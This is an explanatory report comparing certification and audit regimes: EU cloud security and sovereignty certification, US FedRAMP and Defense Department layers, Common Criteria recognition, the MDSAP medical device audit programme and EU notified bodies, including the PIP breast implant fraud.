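In January 2026, the European Commission proposed removing the disputed question of sovereignty from certification. Its proposal, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), would replace the 2019 Act. According to Cullen International's analysis of the draft, certification would remain voluntary unless another law required it, and would address only technical risks. ENISA would normally have 12 months to develop a scheme after the Commission requested one.

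The deadline would probably have done little to speed up the EUCS. ENISA had a first draft ready 20 months after the 2019 Act was passed, and most of the delay came later, when governments disagreed about what the scheme should include. Removing ownership requirements from the scheme addresses that disagreement more directly than a deadline would.

The Commission also expects savings from less duplication. It blames differing national schemes for fragmentation and extra compliance costs. The European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, reports that the whole proposal could save businesses up to €14.6 billion. This figure is the Commission's forecast for its own proposal, and it covers much more than cloud certification.

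Risks from foreign suppliers would fall under a separate part of the law. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the Commission could designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers those countries control as high-risk. These suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, and operators in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally.

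In May 2026, governments generally welcomed the changes to certification and its voluntary nature, although they wanted a larger role in the process and questioned some deadlines, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026). The rules on suppliers were more controversial. At a ministers' debate in June, covered in Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*, Sweden supported EU rules because the voluntary approach to 5G networks had led to fragmentation. Finland welcomed the freedom to go beyond the European measures, which would make the common rules on suppliers a minimum.

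France called for a joint assessment of technical and non-technical risks. It has long sought European guarantees equivalent to SecNumCloud, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission relaunching work on cybersecurity certification schemes by revising Cybersecurity Act*. A narrower certificate will not by itself stop France from seeking those guarantees.

The proposal is still under negotiation. In early December 2026, member states reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries because they feared economic retaliation from China (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment. This may be fairer to suppliers that pose no danger, but regulators would have to build a case against each company, and a government that fears retaliation may also hesitate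 to act against a single prominent firm.

### Separate levels for sovereignty

The Commission has already graded sovereignty in its own purchasing. In April 2026 it awarded four providers a contract worth €180 million for cloud services to EU institutions, and it compared the bidders by means of its Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) describes two measures:

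- A threshold level shows how independent a service is. The upper levels are SEAL-2 for data sovereignty, SEAL-3 for technological autonomy and SEAL-4 for full sovereignty.
- An overall score combines 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, operations and technology.

The threshold matters because an overall score can hide a serious weakness. A provider fully exposed to foreign law could make up the lost points in another of the eight categories, such as environmental sustainability. Security and compliance is also a category, so the framework does not completely separate sovereignty from technical security.

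A second proposal would extend this approach to public buyers across the EU. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June, states that certification under the Cybersecurity Act suits technical criteria but not sovereignty concerns. It creates four "Union assurance levels", which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

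1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider demonstrates independence from countries outside the EU.
3. The service meets criteria on EU ownership, control and personnel.
4. The supply chain is fully transparent and controlled, with no interference from outside the EU.

Despite their name, these levels grade how independent a service is, whereas the Cybersecurity Act's basic, substantial and high levels grade how thoroughly its security has been checked. All public bodies would need at least level 1. Member states would use risk assessments to decide which activities need levels 2 to 4. The Commission could also open level 3 to services under foreign control if the country concerned had specific safeguards in place.

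Separate technical and sovereignty grades let buyers see how a service rates on each. Suppose an American-owned service has passed the strictest technical assessment but reaches only sovereignty level 1, while a small European one reaches level 3 with a middling technical grade. If a single top certificate required both strong security and European ownership, neither service would get it, and buyers could not tell why. With both grades, a museum could choose the American service, and a foreign ministry could ask the European provider to improve its security.

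The proposal also treats support for European industry separately. Public buyers would award points for European added value, such as hardware designed or made in the EU, and the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Opponents of SecNumCloud's conditions have long suspected that these were partly meant to protect local companies. The proposal gives that aim an explicit and limited weight, so bidders can work out how it affects their scores.

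The new levels could still lead to forum shopping. An auditing organisation would examine the service, and an authority in the member state where the provider is established would then recognise the service's level. A provider therefore has a reason to establish itself in a member state whose authority it expects to be generous. The proposal provides for cooperation and mutual assistance between authorities, but these help only if an authority is willing to challenge another's decision.

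Once the EUCS is finished, the Commission intends to use it to show that a sovereign service also meets the highest cybersecurity standards. If the new levels become law before then, public buyers will have a common grade for a provider's independence but will still lack a common certificate for its security.

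## US government cloud and the Common Criteria

The EU still has no common certificate for cloud security, but the United States has had a baseline for government cloud services since 2011. An independent assessor examines a service once under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), and any federal agency can use the evidence. The Defense Department then adds its own requirements. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, many countries accept each other's certificates up to a modest depth of assessment. The upper layer there is instead an agreement among a smaller European group to accept certificates for deeper assessments.

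### FedRAMP's levels

FedRAMP's requirements are lists of controls, which are safeguards such as logging who opened which file. The list is longer for systems where a breach could do more harm. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives 156 controls for the Low level, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. A "Tailored" version for simple, low-risk software differs from Low mainly in how much an assessor checks. It also has 156 controls, but the assessor tests only 66 of them and the provider vouches for the other 90.

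The provider hires the assessor, who tests the controls and writes a report. Traditionally, one agency then sponsored the service by reviewing the file and authorising its own use, and other agencies could rely on the same file. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, this was never an approval on behalf of every agency, though many people inside and outside government took it for one. The programme has changed its vocabulary to make that clear. A "FedRAMP authorization" is now called a certification, and Classes B, C and D roughly replace Low, Moderate and High. Class A is a new entry level. Each agency still has to rate the sensitivity of its own system and decide whether the certified service is safe enough to be part of it.

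### What the Defense Department adds

The Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 is for secrets. An older set of counts from the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?* shows how much of each list comes from FedRAMP:

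| | Starting from Moderate | Starting from High |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP baseline | 325 controls | 421 controls |
| Impact level 4 | 363 (38 more) | 421 (none more) |
| Impact level 5 | 372 (47 more) | 430 (9 more) |

A provider at Moderate thus had about nine-tenths of the level 4 list behind it before it approached the Defense Department. It then had to do the following:

1. The provider submits its FedRAMP security plan with an addendum that describes only the defence controls.
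2. An assessor tests what the addendum adds.
3. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which maintains the defence requirements, reviews both parts and grants a provisional authorization.
4. The defence office that wants the service decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own mission.

Salesforce, a business software company, already had a Moderate authorization for its government cloud. According to Salesforce's *DoD IL4*, DISA granted the cloud a level 4 authorization on that basis.

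The control counts understate the difference, because some defence requirements are stricter settings for controls already on the Moderate list, as the assessment firm Coalfire points out in *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Levels 4-5*. An assessor can often check these settings against the existing evidence, but other requirements mean the provider has to build something new. For example, services at level 4 and above that connect to the military's networks must normally go through a special access point, according to the consultancy InfusionPoints, and meeting this requirement can take more effort than meeting dozens of ordinary controls.

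Even where the table shows zero, there is a further requirement. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, describes two routes to level 4. A provider can start from Moderate and add the defence controls, or it can start from High, meet some general readiness requirements and pass a review of its security clearance policy. The defence customer may still ask for the extra controls. So the Defense Department could accept all of FedRAMP's technical evidence and still want to know who would have access to its data.

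### Reuse, cost and delay

Civilian agencies have no published supplements, and the rules now discourage them from creating any. FedRAMP (2026) forbids an agency from demanding more information from a certified provider than the programme requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. An agency with an unusual risk can still ask for more, but it now needs a senior official's approval to routinely ask every provider to fill in an agency questionnaire.

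There is surprisingly little evidence on whether agencies reuse each other's work, even after many years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that authorizations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60 per cent between July 2019 and April 2023. Agencies therefore used the programme more, but the figure does not measure how much assessment work each of them saved. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) also reports that some agencies used services without FedRAMP authorization. In an earlier GAO audit, almost half of the 24 agencies gave the opinion that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. FedRAMP's public marketplace used to show how often agencies reused each certification, but FedRAMP (2026) removed those figures in July.

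GAO found that estimates of the programme's costs varied widely and that actual costs were unclear. A GAO official told MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, that an agency without an estimate can struggle to get money for a cloud service. Without clear cost figures, nobody can say how much the defence supplement saves by building on FedRAMP instead of starting again.

The delays are better documented. By its own account, the programme was "operating in crisis" in late 2024. FedRAMP (2025) reports that final authorisations took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The trouble came partly from a joint board that could authorise services without a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP closed the board in May 2024 and paused the applications before it. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024)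 complained that this left providers with costs and no date for a decision. A shared baseline saves repeated work, but all applicants have to wait if the body that runs it stops processing applications.

### A faster baseline

The current reform, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description with measurements. A provider that might once have written a paragraph about how its staff log in now supplies machine-readable data on whether its safeguards work. Providers no longer need a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the new route for Class A on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August, and the programme will stop taking new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027.

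The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in late October or early November 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Seven products had Class A, nearly 100 were in the process, and none had a full Class B or D. Some products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had certifications from the pilot phase. It is too early to tell whether the quicker route catches as many weaknesses as the slow one.

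The reform also changes what the Defense Department can build on. FedRAMP has removed most of the specific settings it prescribed for individual controls under the old route, and it expects providers to choose their own and compete on quality. If each provider sets its own values, a defence assessor who needs stricter ones has more to check. Impact levels 5 and 6 start from High, according to Schellman. No provider yet has a full certification in the new class that corresponds to High.

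Checks after certification have become stricter in at least one respect. FedRAMP now tests every quarter whether providers answer urgent security messages. In July 2026, 652 certified services responded. Another 10 did not, despite repeated reminders, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications (FedRAMP, 2026). The test is easy to pass, but a provider that ignores five emails would probably also miss a warning about an attack.

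Agencies have been less thorough. Edwards (2026) reports in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* that in June 2026 GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security and told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response. One risk of shared evidence is that each user assumes another is monitoring the service. FedRAMP can tell agencies that a service has changed, but only the agency using the service knows what it stores there.

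### Foreign engineers in the defence cloud

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's computer systems. The department has citizenship requirements for people who handle sensitive data, so the engineers worked through "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who were supposed to prevent espionage and sabotage. Many of the escorts lacked the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. ProPublica documented a weakness that spies could exploit, but did not report any known theft of data through it.

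The stricter layer had some effect. ProPublica found that Microsoft devised the escorts to satisfy defence officials who were worried about its foreign staff, so the citizenship rule at least kept those engineers from working on these systems alone. A purely technical list of controls might not have covered the citizenship of staff.

The defence layer did not detect that the safeguard barely worked. Checking an escort's passport and clearance could not reveal this. An assessor could have found it out by having an engineer send an escort a harmful command disguised as routine maintenance and seeing whether the escort stopped it. According to ProPublica, the arrangement lasted for about a decade, and Pentagon officials under three administrations did not notice it.

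Microsoft repeatedly said that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the 2025 security plan it gave the Defense Department did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. Both layers start from a plan that the provider writes. If the plan leaves something out, an assessor who carefully tests everything in it can still miss the danger, and a second assessor who reuses the plan will probably miss it too.

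In September 2025, the department banned cloud vendors from using personnel based in China on its systems and required them to keep records of the maintenance their foreign engineers perform, ProPublica reported. The records may prove more useful than the ban, because investigators can use them to check what an engineer in any country did. An ownership test would not have helped, since Microsoft is an American company.

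### Where recognition of Common Criteria certificates stops

Under the Common Criteria, the maker of a product such as a firewall or a smart card states what its security functions are supposed to do. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against those claims, and a national body certifies the result. The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL 1 to EAL 7). At higher levels the laboratory sees more of the design and must try harder attacks. At EAL 2 it tests whether the product resists an attacker with basic skills and equipment. At EAL 4 it also examines source code and assumes a somewhat stronger attacker. At EAL 6 and 7 it assumes a highly capable one.

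A firewall, for example, could reach a high level such as EAL 4 even if the functions its maker claimed leave out the one a buyer needs. Governments and industry groups therefore write protection profiles, which set out what every product of a certain type must do.

The international recognition arrangement dates from 2000, and its members agreed a new version in 2014. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that, under the new version, members accept certificates up to EAL 2, with an optional addition for how the maker repairs flaws, and certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, which members develop together. The 2000 arrangement went up to EAL 4, so under the new version members stopped promising to accept each other's deeper evaluations.

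The main reason is that a second country has difficulty verifying evaluations above EAL 2. At EAL 2, two competent laboratories with the same documents and product should reach much the same verdict. At higher levels, the verdict depends more on how skilled the laboratory's attackers are and how long they try. A government cannot judge this from a short public report, and makers are reluctant to show their source code and detailed design to every participating state. Some of the products also protect state secrets. A shared profile can solve part of the verification problem by specifying exactly which tests every laboratory should run for one type of product.

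A smaller European group, SOG-IS, went further in its 2010 agreement. Not all participants could issue certificates that the others had to accept. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* lists Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Spain as the initial certifying countries. Above EAL 4, recognition applied only in particular technical domains. The first was smart cards and similar devices, for which all of these countries except Spain could certify. A domain for hardware with a protective casing was to follow.

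This narrow scope made deeper recognition feasible. Laboratories that specialize in attacking smart cards can agree on which attacks to try and how to rate their difficulty, and a few certifiers can inspect each other's work closely. A country could trust French smart card evaluations without also having to trust a new laboratory elsewhere with no experience of testing chips.

The EUCC, the first scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, succeeds SOG-IS. The European Commission based it on the SOG-IS agreement and procedures, and its certificates are issued at the Act's "substantial" and "high" levels. Recognition used to be limited to a small group of countries that chose each other. It now extends to all 27 EU countries but excludes Britain, once one of the main certifiers. To limit the risk of this wider recognition, the EUCC generally reserves the hardest grades of attack testing for the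 SOG-IS technical domains and for products covered by approved profiles. Certifiers that issue high-level certificates must also be assessed by their peers.

The international arrangement continues alongside the European one, and Sweden's certifier, CSEC, has written procedures for running both. If a European certifier gives a smart card an EAL 5 certificate, all EU countries recognise the full result, but Japan, for instance, has only promised to accept the part up to EAL 2. A buyer there who wants assurance above EAL 2 has to choose to trust the European certifier or pay for another evaluation.

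### A paperclip in a payment terminal

All these agreements assume that a government certifier has reviewed the laboratory's work. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a case in which no certifier had reviewed the laboratory's work on the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card's PIN. The relevant protection profile required such terminals either to detect an added tapping device with high probability or to respond in a way that kept the PIN safe.

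The i3300 did neither. A compartment at the back had enough room for a tapping device. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried the PIN and card details unencrypted. A criminal could then copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from cash machines that had not yet moved to chips. Murdoch and Anderson had published the attack with a colleague in 2008, and criminals had attacked the same terminal in similar ways before that.

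The researchers tried to find out how the terminal had passed, but they could not learn which laboratory had evaluated it and were refused the report. A genuine Common Criteria certification would have made both public. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body entitled to issue certificates had taken part. The British banks' association, APACS, ran this scheme itself and called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". Makers nevertheless advertised their terminals as certified, and GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, appeared uninterested in stopping them.

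The case is little evidence of how often full certification fails, because this terminal was never fully certified, but it does show what the final step is for. In the full scheme, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and the government's review is meant to stop laboratories from competing for business by being lenient. A government can also withdraw a laboratory's licence, but only if the laboratory's name is known. Even these safeguards look weak, because Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained to them of losing business.

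Their second example, the IBM 4758, did have a genuine certificate, at the highest level of the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Banks store secret keys in this tamper-resistant device. The certificate covered the core software and the hardware, which had sensors to detect heat, X-rays and drilling, but not the banking software that ran on top and decided who could extract which keys.

That software refused to export a strong 112-bit key under the protection of a weak 56-bit one. Attackers could get round this by having the device make two weak keys, finding each by trying every possible value, and joining them as the halves of one long key. The search took two days in 2001. The software accepted the joined key as strong and exported the bank's other keys under it, and the attackers could read them because they knew both halves. A higher level of assurance for the hardware would not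 have helped, since the flaw was in the software, which nobody had assessed.

Murdoch and colleagues connect the problem to a warning in a 1970 report for the US Defense Department, whose main author was Willis Ware. Ware wanted the authority responsible for a system to have experts test its design, inspect it again once it was installed, and recertify it from time to time. The Common Criteria cover only the design. FedRAMP leaves a version of the inspection after installation to each agency, which has to configure the certified service and authorise its own system. As for recertification, certificates for payment terminals expire, but usually after the maker has stopped selling the model. The researchers recommend that certifiers also reassess a product whenever they learn that criminals have become more capable.

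## One medical device audit for five countries

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) covers the company that makes a product, whereas the Common Criteria cover the product's design. An auditor examines the company's quality management system, meaning the procedures it uses to design, make and monitor its devices. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use the auditor's report, and each decides for itself how to act on it.

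The maker of an insulin pump needs each country's permission to sell it. The auditor checks that the maker has this permission but does not grant it. Good procedures make it more likely that pumps leave the factory as designed and that the maker hears about failures, but they do not prove that the design is safe.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, started work on the single audit programme in 2012. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its partners ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the EU, Britain and Singapore only as observers.

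### The audit, step by step

The baseline is ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems in this industry. The audit manual by MDSAP (2024) divides the work into 90 tasks in seven chapters and adds national requirements to many of them. Certification companies such as DEKRA and DNV carry out the audits, and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, publishes a list of those it recognises. An audit goes as follows:

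1. The maker hires a recognised auditing organisation. The audit has to cover every member country where the maker sells devices, unless all of those devices are exempt there.
2. The auditor reads the maker's quality documents and judges whether it is ready for a visit.
3. On site, the auditor looks at management, then at how the company handles complaints and faults, and then at design and production. Early findings guide later choices. If customers complain about cracked casings, for example, the auditor can pick the casing's design file for closer study.
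4. The auditor grades each failing from 1 to 5, and the maker proposes corrections.
5. The auditing organisation sends its report to the regulators, who decide separately how to respond.
6. The auditor returns for a partial audit in each of the next two years and a full one in the third.

Under the rule on markets in step 1, a maker that sells in Brazil cannot leave it out of the audit just because its requirements are inconvenient.

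### One death, five sets of deadlines

Some tasks have no national additions, including the first, on planning the quality system. The task on adverse events, such as injuries and dangerous malfunctions, has several pages of additions. Its common part requires the auditor to check that the company can identify events it may have to report, reviews every complaint for such events and meets each country's deadlines.

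Suppose an insulin pump on sale in all five countries gives a patient in Toronto a fatal overdose. The auditor would later check the company's records against these rules:

| Country | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|
| Canada | The maker sends the health minister a preliminary report within 10 days. |
| United States | The maker reports to the FDA within 30 days, or within 5 working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. |
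| Brazil | The company that registered the pump in Brazil reports within 10 days. For a death in Brazil, it would have 72 hours. |
| Australia | The maker tells the regulator or its local sponsor as soon as practicable. |
| Japan | The factory tells the company that holds the Japanese marketing authorisation as soon as possible, and that company reports to the regulator. |

The auditor can compare the dates in one complaint file with all five rules, which should be much quicker than five visits. These additions make sure that regulators in the other four countries hear about the death in time to warn hospitals, though they would not reveal what was wrong with the pump.

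### Grades and reports

MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) contains the rules for grading a failing, which amount to

grade = q + r + p + d, with a maximum of 5.

Here q is 3 if the failing concerns a part of the standard that directly affects safety and performance, such as design, and 1 if it concerns a supporting part, such as document control. The term r is 1 if the failing also came up at a recent audit, p is 1 if the company has no procedure and also fails to do what the rule requires, and d is 1 if the company has released defective devices. Otherwise, each of these three terms is 0.

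In one of MDSAP's examples, a company sells in Australia, Canada and the United States, but its procedure for adverse events leaves out Australia. After an event in Canada, it informs the Canadian and American regulators but not the Australian one. Reporting to regulators belongs to the direct category, so the failing starts at grade 3. It rises to 4 because the company had no procedure for Australia and did not report there. If the auditor had found the same failing at the previous audit, the grade would be 5. A breach of a national requirement can therefore count as heavily as a breach of the baseline.

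The auditor has some discretion over q. If the auditor treated the missing Australian procedure as a documentation fault, the grade would start at 1 and end at 2. MDSAP instructs auditors to choose the requirement that gives the higher grade, but an auditor who wants to keep a client could still argue for the lower one.

MDSAP's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) requires the auditing organisation to warn the regulators within five working days if it finds a grade 5 failing, more than two grade 4 failings, fraud, counterfeit products or a threat to public health. In those cases, the full report is due within 45 days of the audit instead of the usual 90. It includes the maker's plans for correcting each failing and, for grades 4 and 5, evidence that the maker has carried them out. MDSAP deliberately gives no overall mark, so each regulator has to weigh the failings itself.

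### What each regulator does with the report

Canada is the only member that makes the audit compulsory, according to *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026). It requires the audit for devices in all but the lowest of its four risk classes. FDAnews' *US, Brazil Add New Auditing Bodies for MDSAP* reported that manufacturers without an MDSAP certificate faced suspension of their licences when Canada introduced the requirement in early 2019.

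In Japan, the audit can spare a company other on-site visits. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, presented a 2024 survey in which 85 per cent of respondents said MDSAP had enabled them to reduce on-site audits. Brazil's regulator uses MDSAP audit reports to grant the manufacturing certificates it requires for the two riskiest classes of device, as its official Thiago Cunha explained at the same workshop. After an urgent warning, the regulator may suspend a product or send its own inspectors. Levy and colleagues report that Brazil may make the audit compulsory for foreign manufacturers. Australia accepts MDSAP as one of several kinds of overseas evidence about a manufacturer.

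Participation is voluntary in the United States. The FDA can take participants off its list for routine inspections, but it still inspects when it suspects a problem, when it follows up on earlier violations, and before or after it approves certain products, according to Mafnas in *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits*. In its review, the FDA does not count failings that concern only other countries' rules. It would disregard the missing Australian procedure in the example above, but the Australian regulator would have reason to act on the same report.

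The FDA can also ask the auditing organisation to look into a whistleblower's allegation of misconduct by a participating company. This puts more strain on the auditor's independence, because the auditor depends on the company's fees. It therefore matters that the FDA has kept its own power to investigate.

South Korea, an affiliate rather than a full member, has added its own threshold to the shared grades. Its regulator normally reviews the MDSAP report instead of inspecting the factory, but it visits if the auditor found one grade 5 failing or at least two grade 4 failings. This is stricter than MDSAP's rule for urgent warnings, which requires three grade 4 failings. Korea can set this threshold because it receives the individual grades and not just a certificate. In 2025, manufacturers submitted 54 MDSAP reports or certificates, and the regulator waived the visit in 40 cases, according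 to the Korean slides published with Ishibashi's.

Korea also lets makers combine the two audits. The auditor checks the common requirements once and spends extra days on the Korean ones, much as assessors of US government cloud services test only what the defence rules add. Different deadlines were an obstacle at first, because Korean rules gave auditors 7 days to submit a full report and MDSAP gave them 45. Korea now asks for the failings within 7 days and the full report within 45.

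### The United States adopts the baseline

Until February 2026, auditors had to check manufacturers against both ISO 13485 and a separate American quality rule. On 2 February, after a two-year transition, the FDA replaced its rule with one that incorporates ISO 13485 by reference (IntuitionLabs, *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook*). It introduced a new risk-based method for its own inspections the same day (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026, *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*). MDSAP revised its audit manual to match (NSF, *MDSAP Audit Approach Update*).

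Much of the American supplement is therefore now part of the baseline, although the United States still has separate rules on matters such as adverse events and recalls. A manufacturer that used to keep two sets of procedures for much the same purpose can now keep one.

The FDA has adopted ISO 13485 but does not accept everyone who certifies against it. The FDA Group's *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone* warns device makers that an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate does not replace an FDA inspection. An MDSAP report can replace a routine inspection, even though both kinds of audit start from ISO 13485 and the same company may perform them. Under MDSAP, the FDA receives the auditor's detailed findings and helps to supervise the auditor.

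### How regulators supervise the auditors

The regulators do this supervision themselves rather than leave it to private accreditation bodies. IMDRF's *MDSAP Assessment and Decision Process for the Recognition of an Auditing Organization* (2021) sets out a cycle of three or four years. Before regulators recognise an auditing organisation, their staff study its documents, inspect its head office and watch its auditors at work in factories. The Brazilian slides mention three witnessed audits before recognition and at least one at each later assessment. Assessments follow every year, and at the end of the cycle the organisation must earn recognition again.

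Assessors grade an auditing organisation's failings from 1 to 4. A breach of the general standard for certifiers starts at 1, and a breach of the extra requirements for medical device auditors starts at 2. If the same failing comes up twice in a cycle, the grade rises by one. Assessors who want to give a lower grade than these rules imply must explain why in writing.

An auditing organisation that performs badly has to propose a plan to fix the problem and prove that it has worked. If the problem persists or is serious enough, the case goes to a joint committee of the regulators for a formal decision. The committee can narrow the range of audits the organisation may do, suspend its recognition or revoke it. MDSAP's *Appeal Flowchart* gives the organisation 15 days to appeal.

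Such procedures deter leniency only if regulators use them, and governments seem not to have used their similar power under the Common Criteria. Under MDSAP, regulators may also visit any participating factory to check an auditor's work. These visits could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat if regulators make enough of them and choose some of the factories at random.

Makers still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors still have an incentive to be lenient. That incentive is weaker than under full mutual recognition, because regulators see the detailed findings and none of them has to accept the auditor's conclusion. A lenient conclusion does little for a maker if the findings make the FDA suspicious. The maker gains more if the auditor leaves a problem out of the report, and witnessed audits offer only limited protection against this because auditors know when a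 regulator is watching.

A single audit also removes some independent checks. If two regulators each independently caught 60 per cent of a factory's serious faults, they would catch 84 per cent between them, by the earlier formula for two layers. A joint audit that replaced both would have to catch 84 per cent to protect patients equally well. However, no protection is lost if one of the regulators would never have inspected the factory.

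### Participation, cost and patient safety

MDSAP gives the FDA yearly information about many foreign factories that it would otherwise rarely inspect. In the 2025 fiscal year, 79 per cent of the FDA's own inspections took place in the United States, while 65 per cent of MDSAP audits took place elsewhere, according to FDA slides from the workshop where Ishibashi spoke. Participants supplied 59 per cent of the separate items in the highest-risk class that importers declared in 2025. The extra information seems to me the best argument that the programme could improve safety as well as save work.

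Manufacturers were slow to join at first. Halfway through the pilot, the regulators had recruited 45 of the 330 they wanted, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. The number of participating factories and other sites rose from 229 in early 2017 to 3,734 in early 2019, when Canada's requirement took effect. Growth has since slowed to about 4 per cent a year, and 7,646 sites were taking part by March 2026. This suggests that more manufacturers joined because of the Canadian requirement than because they expected fewer inspections. Only 53 per cent of the sites are registered with the FDA, so auditing the rest does not reduce its workload.

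The evidence on cost is thin. In the Japanese survey, 67.5 per cent of respondents saw a cost benefit, but Ishibashi gives no sample size, and the percentage could come from as few as 40 respondents. The survey also recorded opinions, not what companies spent or how many working days they saved. The regulators concluded from the pilot that the programme was viable, but they had set the criteria for viability themselves.

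Even less evidence is available on the quality of the findings. Auditors completed 31,426 audits in 82 countries from January 2018 to May 2025, but that total does not show how many dangerous faults they found, or whether FDA inspectors would have found more in the same factories. Sending both auditors and FDA inspectors to a random sample of factories would show which group finds more.

These figures don't measure the programme's effect on patient safety. Researchers would have to compare injuries and recalls linked to similar factories inside and outside the programme, but companies that join voluntarily may already be more careful than others. Canada switched to MDSAP from an earlier Canadian certification scheme in 2019, so comparing injuries before and after would at best show whether one kind of audit works better than the other.

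## Europe's competing medical device certifiers

MDSAP auditors report to regulators, who make their own decisions. In the European Union the certifier itself decides, and its certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device in every member state. The EU calls these certifiers notified bodies, because a member state designates each one and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Most are companies that compete for manufacturers' business. The EU also gives notified bodies a role in checking some high-risk AI systems.

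### From application to CE mark

Makers of the simplest devices declare for themselves that their products comply. The maker of a breast implant or an artificial hip needs a notified body:

1. The maker sets up a quality system and prepares a design file with test results and clinical evidence.
2. It applies to any notified body designated for that kind of device, in any member state, and pays the fee.
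3. The notified body audits the quality system, examines the design file and issues certificates.
4. The maker puts the CE mark on the device and can sell it throughout the EU.
5. The notified body returns for regular audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificates.

The common rules set the maximum as well as the minimum that a member state can require. It cannot demand its own tests before a certified device goes on sale, although it can restrict a device that it considers dangerous. Patients in every member state therefore depend on the judgement of each notified body, including any that are lenient. The CE mark comes with the notified body's number, but few patients would know which bodies are lenient.

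### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997. The design file that TÜV approved in March 2004 named a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel since October 2002. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes how employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming.

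TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without discovering the fraud. French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010. By then the company had sold nearly a million defective implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses la responsabilité du certificateur allemand confirmée*, which gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America.

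Comparing PIP's purchases of Nusil gel with its implant production would have exposed the fraud years earlier. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it did not falsify the entries for Nusil gel. Purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year.

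TÜV replied that auditors work by sampling and that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought several other gels from Nusil, made other products and could have drawn on old stock. TÜV also argued that until late 2009 PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' did, so nothing suggested a problem with the gel. Old stock could plausibly cover a month or two, but much less plausibly a whole year of high production without a single purchase.

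Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of the certifier. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

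This left a gap, because the best evidence of the fraud was in records that a notified body had no general duty to read. French judges avoided the problem by noting that TÜV's auditors had looked at the purchasing records and so should have noticed what was missing.

### Thirteen years to establish fault

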